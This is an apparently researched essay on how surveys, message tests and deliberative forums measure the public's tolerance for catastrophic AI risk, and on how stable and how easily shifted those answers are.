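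Whether the extinction headlines seemed to raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm depended partly on the answer scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, a smaller share of the scale. Once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing, this last result could easily have been chance.

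The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of 10. The drop was borderline statistically significant after the same kind of adjustment. The third and largest experiment found a slight rise instead, indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, at least from reading five headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect.

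The experiments also show that results depend on exactly what a survey asks people to rate. The first asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. The researchers realised that people might be mixing likelihood with impact, so later experiments asked about each separately. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of both about equally. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes participants as much more worried about present risks, which is true of their likelihood ratings but not their impact ratings.

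It is strange to rate the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of biased decisions. Like the Germans who rated AI destroying humanity, respondents may have rated how serious the issue felt instead of imagining that the catastrophe had happened. If people do the same when a survey asks what chance of extinction they would accept, their limits will be too high.

These changes aren't framing effects, because the headlines made different claims about AI. The same is true of a message test by the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to push for stronger AI policy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about familiar harms instead of extinction, because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

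Researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people don't seem to reject every message about mass death.

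The scores are relative, so one theme would come last even if everyone found all 18 messages compelling. With only three messages per theme, a single message can change a theme's average a lot. One about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been neutral. The test measured which messages people said they found compelling, not whether they signed a petition or how much risk they would accept. Someone who finds a message about extinction far-fetched may still refuse to accept a 0.1% chance of extinction.

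The Seismic Foundation's advocacy aim is a reason to be cautious about its campaigning advice. But its finding that messages about existential risk did worst doesn't obviously support its views, since its paper treats that risk as real.

None of these experiments tested for a pure framing effect, in which the same facts are worded as a gain or a loss. Researchers could start with the Australian question about a ten-year delay. They could tell half of a new sample that the delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and the other half that it would raise the chance of *avoiding* catastrophe from 95% to 99.5%. Removing nine-tenths of a danger sounds much more impressive than adding 4.5 points to an already high figure.

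The effect of framing AI as a race with China is harder to test, because mentioning China usually gives people new information. Isolating the framing would require every version of the question to state the same facts about what China would do and how dangerous its AI would be. Naming the source of a warning can also give people information, since an engineer who has seen a model misbehave knows more than a celebrity does. YouGov's pause question came closest to testing the effect of the source, but it added the technology leaders and their warning together.

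### What survives rewording

Supporters of particular policies generally outnumber opponents, however the question is worded. In 2023, more people supported a pause than opposed it in every version of the question. Two polls also found majority support for a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, though the size of the majority varied a lot despite very similar wording. A Monmouth University poll in January 2023 found 55% in favour and 41% opposed, while Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour and 21% opposed.

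Broader questions are less reliable. When people have to decide for themselves what "AI" means, even the direction of opinion can reverse between polls. When Monmouth asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 41% expected more harm and only 9% expected more good. In Rethink Priorities' poll a few months later, 31% expected more harm and 48% expected more good. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people picture something hostile. The polls also used different answer options and samples, which may explain part of the difference.

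AI ranked below nuclear war and climate change in YouGov's ratings of concern, YouGov's British list, Rethink Priorities' single-choice question and the British open question. Its exact rank was less stable. For example, Americans were more concerned about AI than about asteroids, but thought asteroids were more likely to end humanity. The rankings date from 2023 and 2024 and may be out of date, because the share of people who name AI unprompted has risen since.

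The numbers people give for the chance of extinction change drastically with the wording and answer format. Regulators don't need these numbers if they only want to know whether the public would support a slowdown, but a risk threshold has to be a number. Limits of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million differ by a factor of 10,000, while the same graduates' estimates differed by a factor of 600,000 between two surveys.

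## Whether stated risk tolerances are stable

A change in someone's stated risk tolerance doesn't always mean that their actual tolerance has changed. Suppose Ruth says in a March survey that she would accept a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe, and in a September survey she says 1%. She may have mistyped. She may have heard over the summer that AI was helping to treat her sister's disease, which is a sensible reason to accept more risk. Or the September survey may have opened with questions about coin tosses, which made 1% look small.

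Careless errors raise stated risk tolerances about as often as they lower them, so they mostly cancel out in the average of a large sample. A questionnaire that biases everyone's answers in the same direction gives a misleading average no matter how many people answer it. If the average changes because people have learned something relevant, the new average is the better guide to what they want.

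If tolerances are stable, people who have learned nothing new should give similar answers when researchers ask again. They should also give matching answers to questions that differ only in form, accept small risks more readily than large ones, and make other choices that fit their answers. Passing one of these tests isn't enough, because someone who types "1%" in reply to every question will pass any retest, even though researchers can't learn her limits from her answers.

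### Asking the same people again

The best retest evidence on risk tolerance concerns money. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used it to study how AI financial advisers react when a client's answer changes. In a national American survey, 3,712 people chose one of four levels of financial risk in 2007 and again in 2009. By the second interview 41% had changed their answer, though only 7.5% had moved by two levels or more. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.47. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answers perfectly predicted the second, and 0 that they were no help.)

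A retest in Berlin gave a similar result without a financial crisis like the one in 2008, which may have changed some people's minds. 109 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, then rated it again six months later. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.54, and a third of the people changed their rating by at least two points.

The standard way to interpret such figures treats each answer as a true attitude plus a random error:

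reliability = variance of true attitudes ÷ variance of answers

If people's attitudes haven't changed and they aren't repeating their first answer from memory, the retest correlation estimates the share of variation between people's answers that reflects real differences in attitude. About half of the variation would then be noise.

Random error of this size matters even in a large survey. Suppose the median limit for AI risk is 0.1%, and 16% of people say they would accept more than 10%. If the answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and have a reliability of 0.5, only about 8% of people would really accept that much. The error doesn't change the median, but it roughly doubles the apparent number of people with extremely high or extremely strict limits.

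Attitudes to AI look about as reliable as attitudes to financial risk. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,241 Americans the same questions in early spring and again in summer 2026. The correlation between the two surveys was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for views on new local data centres. Overall opposition to data centres rose between the surveys, but the correlation doesn't capture this, because it would be 1 even if everyone had become more opposed by the same amount.

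### Preference reversals

People can also give the same answer every time without having a settled preference. The classic evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. One of their pairs of bets was:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

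The bets are worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94), but the first is much safer. In the main experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in six such pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student who would rather play the safer bet should ask more for it, but 73% of the students put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

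| All answers in the main experiment | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether carelessness could explain this. Suppose each student has a real preference but sometimes slips when choosing and sometimes when pricing. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the student really prefers the safer bet, and label the cells of the table *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row. Then, whatever the rates of the two kinds of slip,

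p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25. The closest fit is *p* = 0.5, at which students should have reversed equally often in each direction. They actually reversed 42.5% of the time in one direction and 3.1% in the other. Random error alone can't produce that imbalance.

Their explanation is that choosing between bets and pricing them draw attention to different things. When people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds. When they choose, they give the odds more weight. An interview transcript shows how consistent each method can be. One student chose the safer of two bets all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but he priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. A retest of either his choices or his prices would have shown a stable preference,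 even though the two imply opposite preferences.

Even with long instructions and real money at stake, 11 of 14 students still reversed their preferences at least some of the time. In interviews afterwards, six of the 11 changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only when the experimenter showed how she could keep taking their points by trading the bets back and forth, and two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found the same pattern in Las Vegas, including with bets that lose money on average.

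Psychologists take results like these as evidence that people construct preferences while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent. But the paired bets were almost equally valuable, so a small influence could reverse which one people preferred. If one bet had been worth $40 and the other $4, people would presumably have favored the first whether they were pricing the bets or choosing between them. Constructed preferences may therefore be reliable enough to show that someone prefers a 0.1% risk of extinction to a 10% risk, but too imprecise to show whether her limit is 0.1% or 0.3%.

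The value people put on safety also depends on how it is measured. *Valuing the Prevention of Non-fatal Road Injuries* (Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips, 1995) reports a national survey that the British government commissioned in 1991. The survey used both *contingent valuation* and *standard gambles*. In contingent valuation, people say what they would pay for a hypothetical improvement, such as a lower chance of injury. In a standard gamble, they say what risk of a worse outcome they would accept for a chance of avoiding the injury altogether. The two methods rest on the same economic theory, but they gave substantially and systematically different values.

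The Australian SARA survey asked people whether they would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for longer lives, which is a kind of standard gamble. An equivalent question would describe the same benefits and ask people to name the largest risk they would accept. If many people refused the 1% risk but then named 2% as their limit, their answers would show the same reversal as the students' answers.

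### Paying the same for more safety

*Scope insensitivity* means giving nearly the same answer when the size of a harm or a probability changes greatly. Suppose a driver would pay £50 for a device that cuts her yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and also £50 for one that cuts it by 4 in 100,000. Her first answer implies that the value of a statistical life is £5 million, and her second £1.25 million. If most people answer like this, the researcher effectively sets the estimated value by choosing how large a risk reduction to ask about.

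British researchers found that the amount people would pay for safety often changed little with the size of the risk reduction, even though respondents had discussed the issues in focus groups and had plenty of opportunity to revise their answers. Respondents may see both the smaller and the larger reduction as tiny. Some may also be paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which doesn't depend much on the number of lives saved. A limited budget can justify paying less than four times as much for four times the safety, but not when the amounts are as small as £50.

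The most influential guidance on when such surveys are credible followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel, co-chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether surveys could put a value on environmental damage. In 1993 the panel concluded that they could give courts a starting point if researchers met strict conditions. It said interviewers should preferably meet people face to face, describe a specific programme accurately, and have them vote for or against it at a stated cost. Interviewers should also remind people of their budget and of the alternatives, let them decline to vote, and ask why they voted as they did. The panel also said the results should be distrusted if people's answers varied too little with the scale of the environmental damage.

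By these standards, the SARA question about delaying advanced AI is seriously incomplete, because it states how much a ten-year delay would reduce the risk but apparently not what people would give up by waiting.

*Contingent Valuation Surveys* defends contingent valuation, arguing that such surveys aren't typically insensitive to scope. It also points out that much of the criticism appeared in a collection sponsored by Exxon. The company had an interest in discrediting a method that could increase what it owed for the Exxon Valdez spill, although that doesn't make the critics' findings wrong.

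Some scope tests are easier to pass than others. In the Chinese and South Korean studies of self-driving cars, more people accepted the lower death rates than the higher ones. But each participant saw every rate, so anyone who wanted to seem consistent could tell which were lower. Showing each person only one rate and comparing the groups is a stricter test. Even then, researchers need to check the size of the difference. If 52% of people accept a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and 49% accept a 1% risk, a large enough survey would detect the difference, but most people would still be ignoring a ten-thousandfold change in risk.

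### What extinction adds to a catastrophe

The extinction risk people will accept should depend on how bad they think extinction would be compared with other disasters. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

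With today's population, the first step means 6.4 billion deaths. The second means 1.6 billion more and also prevents all future generations from existing. People who consider the second step worse, even though the first kills four times as many people, therefore see extinction as uniquely bad because it ends humanity's future.

Different groups read different versions. One replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe but not from extinction. In the "utopia" version, survivors and their descendants would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

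| Version | UK public: extinction uniquely bad | US public: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% |

The utopia version adds facts about what extinction would destroy, so people had good reason to answer differently. The reminder is harder to classify, because it mostly spells out what "100%" already implies. It still doubled the share of people who saw extinction as uniquely bad, so many people had probably not been thinking about the future when they answered without it. These percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in another order, but including them makes little difference. In Britain, the reminder would still raise the share from 19% to 39%.

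Ruth's limit could change after a short reminder about humanity's long-term future. Researchers would then have to decide which answer better represents what she wants. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the unprompted answers may not be people's considered views. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad. However, a reminder about the suffering of the 6.4 billion might have pushed people the other way. Among 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% saw extinction as uniquely bad without any prompt. People who have thought a lot about the subject may therefore have more settled answers.

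In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how likely extinction from any cause would have to be this century for preventing it to be society's very highest priority. This threshold is somewhat closer to a limit. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, well above the median estimates of the actual chance, which were 5% in the United States and 15% in China.

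Some of these answers conflict. Of the 185 Americans, 71% put the probability of extinction below the level at which they said preventing it should be the top priority. But 63% agreed with a statement that it should be the top priority. At least 63 people must have given both answers.

The required probability was also easy to change. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Their median for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others. Thinking about the city may have helped them see how much larger a global catastrophe would be, which would be a good reason for a lower answer. But they were no more willing than the others to spend limited resources on preventing extinction rather than on healthcare, education and other services.

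A separate lesson on multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change people's priorities either, although it coincided with a fall in the median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%. People's priorities may be more stable than the probabilities they give to explain them.

### Refusing at any price

Some of the Australians who refused SARA's 1% risk of catastrophe might have refused however small the risk was, for very different reasons.

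A respondent may refuse the risk as a protest against the question, because she thinks nobody should be allowed to offer such a deal. Researchers who study what people would pay for something often remove protest answers from their data. Doing so here could change the result. If 50 of 100 people refuse and a researcher removes 20 of them as protesters, 50 acceptances and 30 refusals remain, so an even split becomes a 63% majority for taking the risk. The protesters' objection is also directly relevant to whether companies may impose the risk.

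Another person may refuse on principle to trade a risk of extinction for money or extra years of life. Coleman and colleagues mention the *lexical precautionary principle*, which puts avoiding the worst outcome ahead of any lesser benefit, however large. But someone who follows it might accept a 1% risk of extinction from AI if the same AI removed a 2% risk of extinction from pandemics, because the total risk would fall.

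Some people may have trouble distinguishing a probability of 1% from one in a billion. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) note in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that it can be difficult to tell whether people treat small probabilities unusually because of their attitude to risk or because of simple errors in reasoning.

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais studied a pattern in how people choose between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both choices, the option with the $5 million prize adds one percentage point to the chance of getting nothing, but most people accept the extra point only when it raises that chance from 89% to 90%, not from 0% to 1%. They may likewise refuse a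 1% risk from AI if they imagine that the world is otherwise safe, but accept it if they think humanity already faces a 10% risk from other causes.

Researchers could separate these groups by asking people why they refused, as the NOAA panel recommended, and then changing the offer. Someone who follows the lexical principle should refuse a longer life that carries even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, but accept an AI that lowers the total risk. A protester may refuse both offers from a company but reconsider if an elected government makes them.

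### How acceptance of AI has changed

The clearest evidence that acceptance changes comes from Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in summer 2023, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. People rated how acceptable it would be for an AI to make seven kinds of decision, such as approving loans, diagnosing illnesses and releasing prisoners. Averaged over the seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%.

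These changes are too large to be sampling error, but the researchers surveyed different people each time. A six-point rise could mean that 6% of people hardened their views and nobody softened, or that 26% hardened and 20% softened. In the second case, individual views would be far less stable than the averages.

The Swiss may have changed their minds for good reasons. By the second survey, 96% had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it, and news coverage of AI had grown rapidly. But the results are weak evidence of views on catastrophic risk, because respondents were told to disregard "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

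Using AI can also make people less worried. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment that randomly divided 1,041 British adults into two groups. The researchers allowed and encouraged one group to use ChatGPT for three office tasks, such as improving an email. The other group had to work without it. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group was less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity. Some may have reasonably concluded that the ChatGPT of 2023 was too limited to be dangerous. Others may have let a good experience with it influence their view of future AI, although help with an email is poor evidence about more capable systems.

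Trends in American opinion on AI risk depend on the question asked. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* reports four polls from August 2023 to January 2026 in which a growing share of people called AI a risk instead of a benefit. By contrast, *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* found that agreement with several views about AI risk hardly changed between summer 2024 and spring 2025.

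Surveying the same people repeatedly can reveal changes that a single scale would hide. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. They grew to feel more dependent on AI, while their positive and negative attitudes towards it both weakened. On a single scale from negative to positive, those two declines could have cancelled out.

Kestin and Soares asked the 89 people at their Harvard event, before and after the event, for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The second time, 54 people (61%) chose the same range, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. If people had changed their answers only through carelessness, about as many should have moved down as up, so the event almost certainly changed some people's estimates.

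### Tests that nobody has run

None of these studies asked the same people twice for an acceptable probability of AI catastrophe. The closest evidence, Annenberg's correlations of 0.55 and 0.64, comes from easier questions with only a few possible answers. A limit on extinction risk can be anything from zero to 100%, and most people have probably never thought about it, so I expect their answers would be less consistent on a retest.

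Researchers also haven't compared equivalent ways of asking people for a limit. Asking graduates for odds instead of percentages, and showing them examples of rare events, changed their *estimates* of extinction risk enormously, but the effect on their limits might be smaller or larger. A simple test would ask half of a sample whether they would accept a 1% risk and ask the other half to type the largest risk they would accept. If the question format doesn't affect people's limits, about the same share should accept 1% in both halves.

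Sensitivity to the size of the risk is also untested, because the published SARA results give acceptance at only one probability.

Some SARA respondents accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe but also asked for aviation-grade safety, though they may have been thinking of different kinds of AI. Nobody has checked whether people with stricter limits are more likely to vote for candidates who would slow AI down or donate to groups that campaign for a slowdown.

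One survey could cover most of these gaps. Researchers could offer each person a single randomly chosen risk, with the same benefits and the same stated alternative, and ask people to explain any refusal. Two months later, they could repeat the question and ask anyone whose answer had changed why. Repeated surveys like this are practical. IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends Wave5 Survey* is part of a series of six in which the same people are invited back about every two months to answer questions about AI.

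## What happens when people learn and deliberate

Most of the survey respondents described so far had a few minutes at most to decide what they thought about AI. Organisers of deliberative events give people information and a weekend or longer to debate it, then ask for their opinions again. If a participant's limit on acceptable risk rises from 0.1% to 1%, they may have heard a good argument or gone along with the rest of their group.

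### How a deliberative poll works

The best-known format is the *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed and now runs from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Organisers first survey a random sample of the public and invite some of them to an event. The participants receive a briefing that outside advisers have checked for balance, with arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small moderated groups and agree on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. At the end, they answer the original survey again.

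Ideally, a control group from the same sample answers both surveys without attending. News stories, or simply thinking about the first survey, could change anyone's answers, so researchers subtract the control group's change:

effect of the event = change among participants − change in the control group

The designers give the second answer more weight because by then people have learned the relevant facts and heard the best objections to their first opinion. This argument is attractive when the topic is extinction risk, since many people will have made up their first answer on the spot. The lab also hopes that informed opinion will provide "durable steers" for companies. But the forums described below surveyed people around the time of the event, so their results can't show how long the new opinions last.

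A participant who has spent a weekend studying AI is also no longer typical of the public. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone else would have to defer blindly to the few people who took part.

### The Meta Community Forum

In October 2023 Meta and the Stanford lab held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 1,545 participants in four countries, with another 1,108 people in control groups. Participants met by video over a weekend and discussed 38 proposals.

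| Country | Thought AI had a positive impact: before | After | Favoured chatbots using past conversations without telling the user: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 78% | 82% | 42% | 30% |
| Germany | 56% | 61% | 34% | 25% |
| Spain | 66% | 75% | 45% | 38% |
| United States | 50% | 54% | 44% | 34% |

American participants' average rating of the proposal on past conversations fell by 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But the American control group's rating also fell, by nearly 0.4 points, so the event explains only about 0.6 points of the drop.

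Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 ratings in each country, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty showed a statistically significant effect, compared with about seven expected by chance. The forum therefore changed some opinions, but there is no clear evidence that it changed most. The lab considers the unchanged opinions informative too, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments.

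The reason participants became more positive about AI is less clear. The published comparison with the control groups covers only the proposals, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. The share of Americans in the forum who had used a chatbot also rose from 60% to 71% around this time. In the British experiment described earlier, using ChatGPT for office tasks made people less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, so hands-on experience may have mattered as much as the discussions.

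The sample was also only roughly random. YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its opt-in panels, and 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited a random selection of these, but only 39% of those invited took part. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusually open to them.

Participants discussed topics such as offensive jokes and romantic relationships with chatbots. Catastrophic risk was not on the agenda, and nobody asked them what level of risk they would accept.

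### Ranking the risks with OpenAI

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise that came closer to the subject, and OpenAI had agreed to consider the results. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes how 1,000 Americans completed a sentence about what they most wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public" by choosing between two possible endings at a time. They could also add their own endings, and participants wrote 44 of the final 136 statements.

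The statement that won most often, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely too much on something they don't understand. Misuse was the highest-ranked type of risk, but statements about oversight and governance did better than those about any particular risk.

Most participants completed a ranking exercise without deliberating. Only six joined a discussion with OpenAI, and there was no second survey to show whether anyone changed their mind. One of the six feared that governments and individuals would hand over so many decisions to AI that people would "lose control over our life". That resembles one kind of catastrophe, but participants weren't asked how likely it was or what chance of it would be acceptable.

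The organisers also removed statements they couldn't act on, and gave the example of the view that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". This was reasonable for a project meant to produce safety tests for OpenAI, but it would be a serious flaw in a study of risk tolerance because it would exclude the views of people who would accept no risk.

### Forums and assemblies since 2024

Later deliberative polls have mostly covered AI products and everyday regulation. At Meta's next forum, in October 2024, nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents that act on a user's behalf, with another 1,033 people as controls. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that in several of these countries participants again came away with a much stronger sense of AI's benefits. Stanford Deliberative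 Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll of 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado, again with control groups. Participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about things like jobs and housing, and neither this poll nor Meta's forum had catastrophic risk on its agenda.

A forum in November 2025 did address acceptable risk, though only on a small scale. In it, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, and six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it.

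This is close to tolerating a risk in the Health and Safety Executive's sense. But the person who approves a bank transfer also benefits from it and bears most of the risk. Nobody can offer each member of the public a similar veto over the training of a frontier model.

*Citizens' assemblies* usually have fewer participants than deliberative polls, last longer and produce joint recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met for four days in November 2025 in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 of those were willing to attend. The organisers drew 40 of the 177 by lot, adjusting the odds to balance the group by age, sex, education and politics.

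In the survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who were concerned about job losses. The assembly then chose its own five priorities: work, the role of the state, access and education, labelling human creations, and responsible use. Uncontrollable AI was not among them, although the participants called for limits on AI's power to make decisions autonomously in their preamble. None of their 20 proposals sets an acceptable level of risk.

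The assembly's members may have decided that a Swiss assembly could do more about unemployment than about superintelligence. They may also have heard little about catastrophe, since the opening lecture covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects.

### The Harvard book event

The clearest change in estimates of extinction risk comes from a talk rather than a deliberative poll. In March 2026, about 180 people heard Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, speak at Harvard. Among the 89 who answered surveys both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

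The change was smaller than those bands suggest. When Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its band, the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. With bands 20 points wide, a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by a whole band.

The audience was far from typical, since 93% already saw extinction risk from AI as a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title probably already find its argument plausible.

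They also heard mainly one side. Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then talked with Kestin for about 35. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier systems would have. But no expert who thought the risk was low had equal time. There were no small-group discussions and no control group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they felt the speaker wanted them to.

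| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers had the most to learn, so it makes sense that they changed their minds more often. But they were also the least able to spot a weak argument or think of what an absent opponent would say. Before the evening event, people's familiarity with the subject had no clear relationship with their estimates. Afterwards, the less familiar tended to give higher estimates, so the event created a disagreement between newcomers and experts.

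### Polarisation, briefings and sponsors

A common worry about deliberation is *group polarisation*, in which a group that already leans one way moves further in that direction after talking. If eight people in a group of ten think AI is dangerous, most of the arguments the group hears will be about danger, and the other two people may keep quiet. Deliberative polls use mixed groups, moderators and balanced briefings to try to prevent this.

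The Meta forum provides some evidence that this works. Before the forum, 44% of the American participants favoured letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, and 36% opposed it. Afterwards, 34% favoured it and 52% opposed it. Spanish participants also changed sides, and differences between people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally shrank. Simple polarisation would have widened the original leads. However, the questions were about product design, on which few people have strong loyalties, so the result may not carry over to questions about extinction.

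Researchers can also avoid the problem by leaving out group discussion. In a study by the Program for Public Consultation (2024), respondents read a briefing and strong arguments on both sides of several AI policies, then made recommendations alone. They also rated each policy from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". A similar scale would work for levels of catastrophic risk, but people answering alone wouldn't have to defend their limit to someone who disagreed.

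The influence of the briefing is harder to remove. People became more positive about AI after forums on useful products and more worried after a talk on extinction, which suggests that what they hear determines which way their views shift. Reviewers can check that a briefing gives both sides, but whoever writes it still has to decide which forecasts of catastrophe to include and how to word them. A briefing that explained small risks using examples such as death by lightning could lower everyone's estimates, as such examples may have done for the college graduates described earlier. Organisers could measure the briefing's influence by randomly assigning small groups to different versions, all of which experts on both sides considered fair.

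Sponsors also decide what people deliberate about. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), Petit and Oleart observed two citizens' panels in Brussels, including one on AI that the Belgian presidency of the EU Council organised in 2024. They argue that the panels' framing and procedure steered participants towards existing policies that suited large technology companies, such as more investment and public-private partnerships. Both panels included demonstrations of the technology that resembled a trade show.

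Petit and Oleart accept that a panel can agree with existing policy for good reasons. Observers also can't tell what the same people would have recommended after a different briefing. Still, the Swiss assembly shows why the concern is reasonable. A centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly, and an EPFL professor gave the opening lecture. The assembly then recommended long-term public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of where the money could go. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people don't always notice when someone has influenced them.

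Meta has responded to some criticism of its forums. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says that the company will disclose more about how it uses the results and is supporting independent researchers who will study the data. These changes make the answers easier to check, but Meta could still leave extinction off the forums' agenda.

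### Whether discussion narrows disagreement about risk

Discussion can bring people's opinions closer together, at least on ordinary policy questions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Google DeepMind researchers had an AI draft statements meant to win a whole group's support, then revise them after criticism. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views converged. The format seems to matter, because views did not converge when people exchanged opinions without a mediator.

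Estimates of catastrophic risk have changed less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group's estimate moved much towards the other's.

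Participants did learn more about why they disagreed. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk, but they expected one of the best of these to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. The two groups were much closer on a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon AI could do such damage and how severe it would be, rather than whether AI is dangerous at all.

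These participants had unusually firm views, and members of the public might change their views more. But the project is the best available evidence on well-informed discussion of extinction risk, and it suggests that such discussion does more to clarify why people disagree than to reduce their disagreement.

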